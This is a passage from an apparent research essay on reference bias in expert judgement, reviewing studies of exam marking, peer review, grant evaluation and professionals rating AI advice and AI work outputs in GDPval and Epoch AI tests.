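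The researchers selected 64 biology answers and 56 English answers whose marks varied, and asked the examiners at day-long meetings why the marks differed. They then sorted the answers into four categories that Black and Newton had proposed in 2016. An answer could belong to several categories.

| Source of disagreement | What happens | Biology (of 64) | English (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural error | The examiner breaks the marking rules | 21 | 15 |
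| Attentional error | The examiner misreads or overlooks something | 23 | 2 |
| Inferential uncertainty | The answer doesn't make clear what the candidate meant | 51 | 35 |
| Definitional uncertainty | The mark scheme doesn't settle what counts as good | 15 | 48 |

A biology candidate wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", when in fact blood vessels do. Examiners who spotted the keyword but ignored the sentence around it gave the answer a mark, which was an attentional error. Another candidate wrote "mindset" where the mark scheme had "psychological effects". Some examiners accepted the word and others didn't. Morin and colleagues attributed this disagreement to inferential uncertainty, because examiners could reasonably differ over whether the candidate knew the material.

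Definitional uncertainty arose when a candidate listed two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones. The mark scheme didn't explain how to treat the wrong ones, so some examiners ignored them and others took off a mark. In English, where definitional uncertainty was the largest category, most of the difficult answers were good in some ways and weak in others. Candidates also made odd claims, such as that £500 could supply a small city with clean water, and examiners had to decide whether plausibility mattered in a test of writing.

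"Mindset" is the example most relevant to reference answers. An examiner who doesn't accept it may doubt that the candidate understood the idea, which is a sound reason, or may simply want the words in the mark scheme, which is reference bias. The mark is the same either way, and none of the four categories distinguishes the two reasons. An examiner's attachment to one way of writing an essay would probably count as definitional uncertainty, which Morin and colleagues use for cases where quality means slightly different things to different examiners.

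Error and uncertainty are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Morin and colleagues classed mental shortcuts as inferential uncertainty, including that of an examiner who said, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." They acknowledge that marks reached this way may be unfair, so some of what they classed as uncertainty was poor marking.

Authority also influenced the classification, because a mark counted as a procedural error when the principal examiner and others said it was outside the acceptable range. Biology examiners openly defended marks that differed from the principal's, but English examiners were often reluctant even to reveal such marks, and their principal had the final say on the "correct" interpretation. The errors could therefore include good marks that the principal disliked as well as bad ones.

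The original mark anchored reviewers, who tended to leave it unchanged. Their marks varied less than those of examiners who marked clean copies, and a mark could be wrong even if a review kept it. The examiners also didn't always remember the marks they had awarded, so some of their explanations were guesses. All the papers came from reviews, so the counts cover unusually difficult answers and can't be used to estimate how often each kind of disagreement occurs in ordinary marking.

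### Correct answers that lose marks

Reference bias is easier to detect in mathematics, because anyone who knows enough can check whether an unusual solution is valid. A pupil might work out 25 × 16 by doubling one number and halving the other, which gives 50 × 8, then 100 × 4, then 400. The method always works, so a teacher who takes off marks because the pupil didn't use columns is penalising a valid alternative, unless the question was meant to test column multiplication.

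In *Multiple Solutions to Problems in Mathematics Teaching*, Bingolbali (2011) gave questionnaires to about 500 classroom teachers and asked them to evaluate pupils' different solutions to problems. The analysis focused on two items about how open the teachers were to such solutions and how they graded them. Bingolbali concluded that the teachers did not value different solutions and had difficulty grading them, even though experts on mathematics teaching strongly advise solving problems in more than one way.

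This is the most direct evidence from marking that graders undervalue valid alternatives, and it comes from a large group. But the two parts of the finding may have different causes. Teachers who don't value a different solution may be comparing it with the method they would have used or taught. Those who have difficulty grading it may not understand it, or may be unsure how much working to expect. They need to scrutinise the answer, as the GCSE examiners did with unexpected ones, and might give full marks after more thought. Teachers may also take less care when grading work on a questionnaire than with their own class, because the marks don't affect any pupil.

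A correct answer can also come from an invalid method. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the method fails for nearly every other fraction. A teacher who withholds marks for it is judging the pupil's reasoning, not penalising the pupil for departing from the teacher's preferred method.

The teachers in the Bingolbali study decided for themselves what an answer was worth, but graders who must follow a rubric sometimes can't give credit to an answer they can see is good. Riess (2015) describes such a case in *Rigid AP Grading Rubrics Disregard Some Good Answers*. Riess, a retired psychology professor, had spent more than a decade grading Advanced Placement psychology, one of the college-level exams that American high school students take. One question in 2015 described the results of a study and asked for a correctly labelled bar graph.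 Graders had instructions to give no credit to anyone who drew two graphs. Riess found an answer with two correct graphs and an explanation of why it is often good for a study to measure two outcomes. The supervisor refused credit without looking at the details of the graphs.

This is one grader's account, in a letter to a newspaper, of a single answer. The rule may have had a good purpose, since a student who isn't sure which graph is right could draw both and hope the grader ignores the wrong one, much like the biology candidate who listed four features of fungi. An examiner could also argue that two graphs didn't meet the task, because the question asked for one. But neither reason seems strong when both graphs are correct and the student has explained why there are two.

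If Riess's account is accurate, the penalty came from the rubric, not from Riess's own ideal answer. A colleague told Riess that the way the rubrics are written makes everyone score the exams alike, but sometimes denies credit to correct but idiosyncratic answers. If all graders follow the two-graph rule, they will agree on this student's mark, so comparing their marks will not reveal the problem.

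### Grading views the grader rejects

The available evidence suggests that professors are less likely than students fear to mark down an answer because they disagree with its political conclusion. *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don't Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, an essay on the website of the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, reports a study of more than 7,200 undergraduates at colleges across the United States. After allowing for race, gender, socioeconomic status and SAT scores, the gap in grades between liberal and conservative students was less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale.

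Research by the sociologist Markus Kemmelmeier, which Inside Higher Ed reported, also found no widespread link between students' political views and their grades. The one exception was that liberal students seemed to get lower grades in some disciplines that conservative students favour.

Averages like these can hide a larger effect, because they include grades from many courses in which students' politics never come up. If only a tenth of a student's grades depended on work that revealed political views, an average gap of 0.1 would correspond to a full point on that work. The gap could also have nothing to do with how professors grade. In the same study, liberal students had closer relationships with faculty, which might help them do better work.

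The essay gives several reasons why professors might not punish undergraduates for their views. Most professors dislike arguing about grades, and many attribute a student's opinions to youth and inexperience. According to the essay, disagreement matters more when it comes from doctoral students or colleagues, who can challenge a professor's own research. This explanation is plausible, but the grade gap alone isn't enough to test it.

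Professors' politics can also affect grading when students' opinions play no part. Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, used voter registration records to identify Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university. Republicans' grades were more spread out, and they gave black students lower grades relative to white students than Democrats did. Sides (2011), in *Partisan grading*, reported the researchers' warning that there was no way to know which approach better reflected students' performance. Bar and Zussman compared groups of professors, not essays that agreed or disagreed with them, so their study is evidence about grading standards rather than reference bias.

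Graders' tolerance of political views they disagree with may also be a poor predictor of their tolerance of other disagreements. Politics students are usually supposed to earn marks for their argument, so a professor can reject an essay's conclusion and still admire the case for it. A doctor grading a treatment plan has to judge the conclusion itself, because it determines which drug the patient will take.

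### Bias or disagreement

The best evidence of reference bias in marking comes from the correct solutions that Bingolbali's teachers failed to value and the two correct graphs in Riess's account. The first suggests that graders may penalise an unfamiliar method, and the second that a rubric can force graders to penalise an answer even when they object. The low correlations between Diederich's readers and the 0.52 for English language and literature are evidence of disagreement. Some of that disagreement may be reference bias, but we can't tell how much because neither study recorded the graders' own answers.

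## Evidence from peer review and grant evaluation

Scientists often make their views public, so a researcher can pick reviewers who probably hold a particular view and send them a paper that supports or contradicts it. Mahoney (1977) did this in *Publication Prejudices* with 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for their work in class. Some psychologists had argued that these rewards backfire because children lose interest in a task once they stop being rewarded for it. Behaviourists almost uniformly denied this.

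### The same experiment with different results

Each reviewer received a short paper about an invented experiment in which some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. The paper reported how much the children played with the puzzles after the toys stopped. All reviewers read the same introduction and method. One group read results that favoured rewards. A second group saw the same graph with two of the curves swapped, so that rewards seemed to do harm. A third group saw no results and was told that the results would be evaluated separately. The last two groups read ambiguous results, with a discussion section that supported the behaviourist view for one group and opposed it for the other.

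Sixty-seven reviewers replied. The table converts their ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means "reject", 2 means "accept with major revisions", 4 means "accept with minor revisions" and 6 means "accept".

| Version | Reviewers | Method | Contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results against rewards | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
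| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, discussion in favour | 13 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, discussion against | 14 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers scored the same method 1.8 points lower when it led to an unwelcome result. Those who saw no results recommended the paper about as favorably as those who saw welcome ones, so the recommendations seem to reflect a penalty for unwelcome results rather than a bonus for welcome ones.

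The last column concerns an accidental error in the paper, which said that eight children had been divided equally into three groups, an impossible split. Three of the 12 reviewers with welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 with unwelcome results. Several psychologists had proposed, as Edwards (1996) discusses, that such differences arise because people tend to accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't. The 10 reviewers' criticism was justified, but the reviewing was unfair because those with welcome results seldom looked hard enough to make the same criticism.

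Mahoney also reported very poor agreement between reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.03 for the method and 0.30 for the recommendation, although reviewers had predicted about 0.7 for both. These figures are weaker evidence of disagreement than they appear. Treating the five versions as five different papers and measuring how far reviewers agreed on which was better reproduces them. Since the method was the same in all five, reviewers had no differences to agree on, and the figure for the method would have been close to zero however consistent they were. The spread of ratings is better evidence. Among reviewers who read the unwelcome results, ratings of the method had a standard deviation of 2.4 on a scale only six points long.

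The study has other weaknesses. The groups were small, and an overall test of method ratings across the five versions was not statistically significant, although the direct comparison of welcome and unwelcome results was. Mahoney used only one topic and inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for. Reviewers also complained that an incomplete paper was awkward to judge. Above all, the study had no group of reviewers who believed that rewards do harm. If such a group had preferred the second version, it would be much clearer that reviewers were responding to their own beliefs.

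### A taste for positive results

Emerson, Warme and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind, published in 2010, with reviewers for two orthopaedics journals. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, reports that 210 reviewers judged two versions of a randomised trial that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. The researchers had invented the trial and planted errors in it. Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97% recommended publication, against 80% for the no-difference version. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They scored the methods sections, which were identical, 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other.

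These reviewers may have liked positive results, whatever they believed about the treatment. A trial that finds a benefit gives surgeons something new to do, and journal editors may find it more interesting. A preference for one's own view would instead push reviewers with opposite beliefs toward opposite judgments.

Suppose surgeons who believe in a treatment give the positive version 9 and the no-difference version 6, while surgeons who doubt it give them 7 and 8. The gaps are 3 and −1. With equal numbers of each group, the average gap is 1, which is the general preference for positive results. Half the difference between the gaps, (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, is the effect of the surgeons' beliefs. An experiment that doesn't record beliefs measures only the average gap, so it would miss the larger effect. And if nearly all the reviewers believed in the treatment, their beliefs alone could produce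 what looked like a general preference for positive results.

Mahoney's two clear-cut versions avoid part of this problem, because both reported an effect of rewards and differed only in its direction.

The preference for positive results may also be weaker outside these experiments. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real medical manuscripts and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates. After adjusting for study characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results, but the confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so a substantial bias remains possible. The reviewers tested for a 2015 conference may have been unusually alert to the problem, according to Discover, which noted that the few earlier experiments had generally found larger effects.

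### Believers and sceptics

In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published an experiment that included reviewers with opposite beliefs about extrasensory perception (ESP). According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he sent 195 parapsychologists and 131 members of sceptics' organisations a hypothetical study in which one person tried to send information to another by telepathy. He varied whether the study was well or badly designed, for example in how it separated the sender from the receiver, and whether it found evidence of ESP. The reviewers then answered nine questions on a seven-point scale.

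Parapsychologists and sceptics both gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. A general preference for positive results can't explain this, because the sceptics rated negative results higher. The sceptics seemed to be more affected than the parapsychologists, but the difference was only marginally significant. Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, so about 39 sceptics were spread over four versions of the study. People with strong feelings about ESP may also have been more likely to reply.

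A sceptic could reply that this isn't bias, because if ESP almost certainly doesn't exist, a study that finds it probably has a flaw that the report doesn't mention. Suppose a fifth of ESP studies have a hidden flaw, and a flawed study finds ESP half the time whether or not it is real. A sound study finds it 80% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. The sceptic puts the chance that ESP is real at 0.1%, and the believer puts it at 90%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives each of them the following chance that a study that finds ESP is flawed.

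| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the result | 20% | 20% |
| After a positive result | 71% | 15% |
| After a negative result | 12% | 31% |

Two reviewers who start from different beliefs can both reason correctly and still reach opposite opinions of the same study. So a preference for results that match their beliefs doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is irrational, although a reviewer whose starting belief is badly wrong will misjudge many studies.

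This defence justifies suspicion of flaws that a report leaves out, but not a lower mark for a procedure that the report describes fully. A believer who sees a positive result has less reason to expect a hidden flaw, but that doesn't justify overlooking an error visible in the report, such as a claim that eight children were divided equally into three groups.

Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, recorded beliefs more directly by asking 94 people what they expected a study to find before letting them read the report. People whose expectations were confirmed rated the method more highly and found the results more important and interesting. This is close to having raters write down an answer before they see any outputs, although the participants predicted a result rather than writing their ideal report.

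Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. Doebel and Hassani (2023) report in a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*, that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced both students and scientists, but particularly the scientists. They also report that only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results. People who are better at finding faults can evidently also be more influenced by their own beliefs.

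### Experts judging their own field

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that experts gave lower scores to grant proposals from their own field, the opposite of what we would expect if experts favoured whatever resembles their own work. They worked with a leading American medical school that was asking for research ideas on diseases of the endocrine system, which controls the body's hormones. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical researchers, which gave 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

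The researchers measured how close a proposal was to an evaluator's work by how much its keywords overlapped with those of the evaluator's publications, using the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. The most distant evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones did, or about 0.9 points higher after the researchers adjusted for each evaluator's general severity. These effects are large, because scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after differences between proposals and between evaluators were removed.

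Boudreau and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that evaluators mark down rivals to protect their own careers. If so, they should have been especially hard on proposals that were both close and novel, but they weren't. The effect also didn't vary detectably with seniority or sex. The second was that distant evaluators are less certain, which should have made their scores more scattered, but there was no sign of this. The researchers favour the third, that experts notice more, and that most of what they notice is faults. For example, any medical researcher may see a proposal's promise, but it takes a specialist to see that the planned measurement won't work.

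This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by ruling out alternatives and did not count the faults each evaluator saw. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reports another study in which the reviewers who knew the field best often gave the harshest criticism, so the result probably isn't limited to one medical school.

The finding contradicts the idea that experts like whatever is familiar, but it doesn't count against reference bias, because an answer can be close to an expert's field and still differ from her ideal answer. In the blood pressure example, the amlodipine and lisinopril answers are equally close to a cardiologist's field, but only one matches what she would have prescribed. A dermatologist may have no preference between the drugs, and so no ideal answer to compare them with. Specialists could therefore give lower scores in their own field partly because they have firm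 ideas there about how to do things. The experiment can't show whether this happened or whether specialists were just better at finding faults, because nobody asked the evaluators what they would have proposed.

### Dislike of novelty

The same evaluators seemed to mark down highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million medical articles. In their main analysis, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty. The researchers suggest that experts misread highly novel work because they interpret it through ideas developed for older problems.

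The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because the researchers could assign evaluators to proposals at random but could not randomly assign how novel a proposal was. The 2.7-point penalty appears only after adjusting for the topic, the author's publications and features of the proposal such as its number of references. Without those adjustments it is 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, and that adding more did not weaken the result. They also accept that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average, in which case at least some of the penalty would be deserved.

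Raters can give an unusual but valid answer a lower score because they dislike novelty or because they prefer their own view. Koehler's sceptics and parapsychologists disagreed about which study was better, so a panel with equal numbers of each would cancel out at least some of the bias towards their own views. Balancing a panel in this way would not offset a dislike of novelty, because a proposal that combines ideas nobody has combined before is unfamiliar to every member, whatever their beliefs. A researcher who finds that raters undervalue an unusual AI output would therefore need to check whether it is unusual only to those raters or to the whole profession.

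### What closeness adds

Experts who are close to a piece of work may favour it and still judge its quality more accurately than anyone else. Li (2013), in the working draft *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure both effects using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

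Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence but similar scientific records. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent ones. Having been cited by one more permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%.

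To separate bias from expertise, Li measured quality independently of the committee. She counted later citations to papers on the proposed topic that the applicant published around the time of the review, whether or not the grant was awarded. At a given level of quality, having another close permanent member still raised the chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points, which she attributes to bias. But committees with a close permanent member were also better at recognising quality. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by about 1.1 points with such a member and 0.7 without one.

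Li estimated that if committees had ignored these connections, the research they funded would have earned 2% to 3% fewer citations. On this measure, close reviewers' knowledge helped decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a similar figure, about 3%, for the published study. In that study's abstract, Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, says more cautiously that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harm. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since work in a large field can receive more of them than equally good work elsewhere.

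Li's reviewers favoured applicants close to them, while Boudreau's evaluators were harder on proposals close to them. Boudreau and colleagues point out that the NIH reviewers in Li's study knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together. The studies also measured closeness differently, Li by citations and Boudreau by shared keywords. Scientists who share many keywords can still disagree about how to study a subject, but a reviewer who cites someone has often found that person's work useful. Citation may therefore be a better sign that an application resembles what the reviewer would have done. If so, experts could be strict about their own subject in general and more generous to people who approach it as they do, though neither study tested this directly.

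*The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives some support to the idea that reviewers' own views of good research affect their scores. The study examined 7,981 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* and found that reviewers favoured authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network. This could be favouritism towards friends, or it could be that people who work together come to share a school of thought, with its own standards for good research.

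### From manuscripts to AI outputs

Uneven scrutiny is the behaviour most likely to affect ratings of AI outputs. A cardiologist might skim an answer that recommends her usual drug and check every dose in one that doesn't. If each answer contained a small mistake, she might find only the one in the second answer. Her comment would be accurate, so an auditor who checked only the comment wouldn't detect the bias. The auditor would also have to look for mistakes she missed in the answer she preferred.

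The sceptic's defence could also justify suspicion of a chatbot's unexpected diagnosis, but not of its choice between two drugs that a cardiologist knows are both good. She would have less excuse than the sceptic for marking down the lisinopril answer, though she would probably feel less urge to, since the answer doesn't contradict anything she believes about the world.

Reviewers also have careers at stake. A grant for a neighbouring laboratory may bring attention to a reviewer's field or take money from it, whereas a doctor paid by the hour to score a chatbot's answers gains nothing if it recommends one drug over another. But people can be partial without material reward. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the reviews recommended acceptance rather than rejection, although the ratings did not affect the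 reviewers or whether the papers were accepted. The authors cared about their papers, and an expert who has just spent an hour writing an ideal answer might feel similarly about it.

Another difference is that a reviewer seldom has a complete ideal answer in mind. Mahoney's behaviourists expected a particular result, but they hadn't written their own version of the paper. A doctor grading a chatbot can easily have a whole answer in mind, down to the drug, the dose and the date of the next appointment. The chatbot's output can then differ from her answer in more ways, although most of the differences may be too minor to matter to her.

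In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 published field experiments and concludes that scores depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know, and that peer review is more reliable at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work. AI developers, however, often need to rank good answers. In the *AIR* experiments, the most useful training pairs were two strong answers with a modest difference in score. If experts judge chatbot answers as they judge papers, that difference will often depend on which expert did the scoring.

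## What happens when experts judge AI outputs directly

Mahoney sent behaviourists papers that supported or contradicted their beliefs, and researchers have since run similar tests with AI advice. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers, who read up to three short descriptions of crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing). A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places where the officer could help close off the area.

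The researchers had already interviewed police officers to learn which place they would favour. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by highway in a fast car, so of the two places, only the one near the highway matched their professional judgement. The researchers randomly chose which place the AI recommended and whether it gave a reason.

### Advice that matches the professional's view

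Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. For recommendations given without a reason, trust averaged 5.26 when they matched police judgement and 4.73 when they didn't. For those given with a reason, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Selten and colleagues estimated that a match raised trust by 0.38 points overall (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Giving a reason had no detectable effect.

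They conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already thought, but their evidence about following is indirect. They found that each extra point of trust in a recommendation went with about 28% higher odds of following it. An extra 0.38 points would therefore raise the odds by about 10%, which would take an officer from a 50% chance of following the advice to about 52%. This calculation leaves out any effect a match has on the decision that doesn't depend on trust.

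The crimes were invented, so neither place was the right answer. If robbers do flee by highway, officers had good reason to trust a recommendation to wait there. The experiment also has the same gap as Mahoney's, since it had no group of officers who expected robbers to take the back roads.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students who knew how to assess patients and decide how urgently they need care. A mock AI system gave them information about these decisions. Participants were more inclined to trust and accept its recommendations when these agreed with their initial diagnoses, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that disagreed.

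The more expert participants may have been more sceptical because they had firmer ideas of the ideal answer. They may also have been reasoning well, because disagreement with someone who is usually right is stronger evidence that the AI made an error. We can't separate these explanations without knowing how often the participants and the AI were each right, and self-reported expertise is a poor substitute for that.

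### When the AI is usually right

Those figures come from *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), in which three professors of otology (the study of the ear), five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed the same 100 images. For the main diagnosis, they chose between chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the images again in a different order, this time with an AI system's diagnosis to refer to.

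The AI was right about 95 of the 100 images. Working alone, the professors were right 78.7% of the time, the senior residents 65.0% and the junior residents 54.4%. The doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases, and at the second reading they switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79.2% of these. Professors switched less often (65.8%) than senior residents (84.0%) or junior residents (79.7%).

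Judging whether the professors were too attached to their own answers, as their acceptance rate suggests, requires knowing how often the advice they rejected was correct. The published counts allow a close estimate. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis 26 times and were right in 11 of those cases, so the AI was wrong in all 11. They also accepted two wrong diagnoses. Since the AI was wrong about only five images, the three professors could have seen wrong advice at most 15 times, leaving at most two other cases of wrong advice. The AI was therefore right in at least 13 of the 15 rejections where the professor was wrong. The same arithmetic gives the ranges for the other groups.

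| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Doctor then adopted the AI's diagnosis | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| AI was right when they differed | 80–83% | 87–90% | 89–93% |
| Correct AI diagnoses that the doctor rejected | 21–24% | 6–10% | 15–18% |
| Wrong AI diagnoses that the doctor rejected | 85–87% | 74–80% | 47–64% |

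Professors turned down correct advice at least twice as often as senior residents did, but they also caught more of the AI's mistakes, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In the 76 cases where they first disagreed with the AI, professors ended up right 59 times, and they would have been right 61 to 63 times if they had always adopted its diagnosis. Junior residents lost far more accuracy by rejecting the AI's advice. They were right in 187 of their 236 cases and would have been right in at least 211 if they had always deferred. An expert who often overrules an AI may therefore be using real knowledge, even when the AI is more accurate overall.

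The three-month gap makes these figures less certain. In 33 cases, a doctor's first diagnosis was correct and matched the AI's, but the doctor's second was wrong. The AI's advice can't explain those changes, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary inconsistency. Some of the apparent rejections could have the same cause. With only three professors, one unusually stubborn or forgetful person could also strongly affect the group's results.

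A less obvious problem is how the researchers decided which diagnoses were correct. Two experienced otologists labelled every image, and the researchers kept only the images on which both agreed. They used these labels both to train the AI and as the correct answers in the test. If the two otologists shared an unusual habit, such as diagnosing fluid on slight evidence, the AI would have learned it and been marked correct for it, while a professor without the habit would have been marked wrong.

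### Accepting advice and scoring its quality

A doctor can turn down advice without thinking it is bad. The cardiologist from the blood pressure example can prescribe only one of the two drugs as the first treatment. She might give the lisinopril answer 5 out of 5 and still prescribe amlodipine, because she thinks the two are equally good and has no reason to switch. Her acceptance rate would be zero even though she has no reference bias.

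People also accept advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 American primary care doctors a description of a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The doctors first decided whether to treat the patient, by prescribing an antidepressant or making a referral. They then saw a randomly chosen AI recommendation and decided again.

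| Doctor's first decision | Changed after the AI recommended no treatment | Changed after the AI recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| Treat | 21.6% | 4.5% |

Contradicting doctors' decisions raised the share who changed their minds by 48 percentage points among those who had decided against treatment, but by only 17 points among those who had decided for it. If doctors were simply attached to their own answers, the two effects should have been about the same. Ryan and colleagues suggest that doctors may fear legal trouble if they ignore a recommendation to treat. Someone paid to score a chatbot's answers has no patient to worry about, so these rates are a poor guide to the scores that person would give.

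The doctors also seemed unaware of some of the AI's influence, or unwilling to admit it. Two-thirds of those who had decided against treatment changed their minds when the AI recommended it, but only about 27% of the group said they would have decided differently without the AI.

Agreement can also be a misleading sign of influence, because a doctor who agrees with an AI might have given the same answer without it. Campagner et al. (2026) developed measures to separate agreement from influence and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. They found signs of clinicians anchoring on their own judgement and of clinicians relying too much on the AI.

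In one experiment, doctors both scored advice and acted on it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told a random half of the doctors that they came from an AI system and the rest that they came from an experienced radiologist.

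Radiologists rated inaccurate advice about one point lower than accurate advice. They also rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, though the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their own diagnoses. The label had no statistically significant effect on the other doctors' ratings, but those doctors were also worse at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice. As with the scientists in Doebel and Hassani's study, the people who were better at spotting faults were also more swayed by something irrelevant.

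This penalty is unjustified in a quality score, since the advice was the same under both labels. But it applies to the source of the advice, not to its distance from the radiologist's own answer, which Gaube and colleagues did not record before showing the advice. A developer would deal with the two differently, because a penalty on everything written by an AI works like severity. It cancels out when an expert compares two AI outputs, but not when the expert compares an AI output with a human one and can tell which is which.

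### Blind comparisons with human work

OpenAI tried to hide the source of the work in *GDPval*, its test of AI on professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their real work, in 44 occupations from nursing to film editing. Each task included a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work such as a report or a spreadsheet (the "deliverable"). The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average.

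For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared deliverables from AI models with those from professionals. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour. Graders rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

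Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If we ignore ties and assume that all the comparisons were equally hard, this means each expert picked the more popular output about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. Experts would also agree 71% of the time if they always agreed on 42% of the comparisons and chose at random on the rest. Some of the disagreement might also come from accountants who prefer a spreadsheet laid out the way they would have done it. The 71% figure is compatible with all of these possibilities, which have very different consequences for training a model.

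The experts' reasons suggest that real defects explain many of the models' losses. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't fully follow instructions, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't provide it, which an expert can object to without having a firm ideal answer in mind. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to check its work more carefully, the black squares disappeared, other formatting errors became less common, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

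As models stop making such obvious mistakes, experts more often have to choose between two sound pieces of work, and reference bias could matter most in these choices. The professional's work may have an advantage because its author shares the grader's training and habits. If it is one unit closer to the grader's ideal answer than the AI's equally good work, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 as in the earlier example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% chance that the grader will prefer the professional's work. A model that had caught up with professionals would still seem to be behind. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody recorded how the graders would have done the tasks themselves.

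The graders may also have recognised some of the AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An accountant who noticed these signs and shared the radiologists' distrust of AI could have given the work lower marks.

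### When the employer sets the standard

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results with a rubric based on the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

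In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

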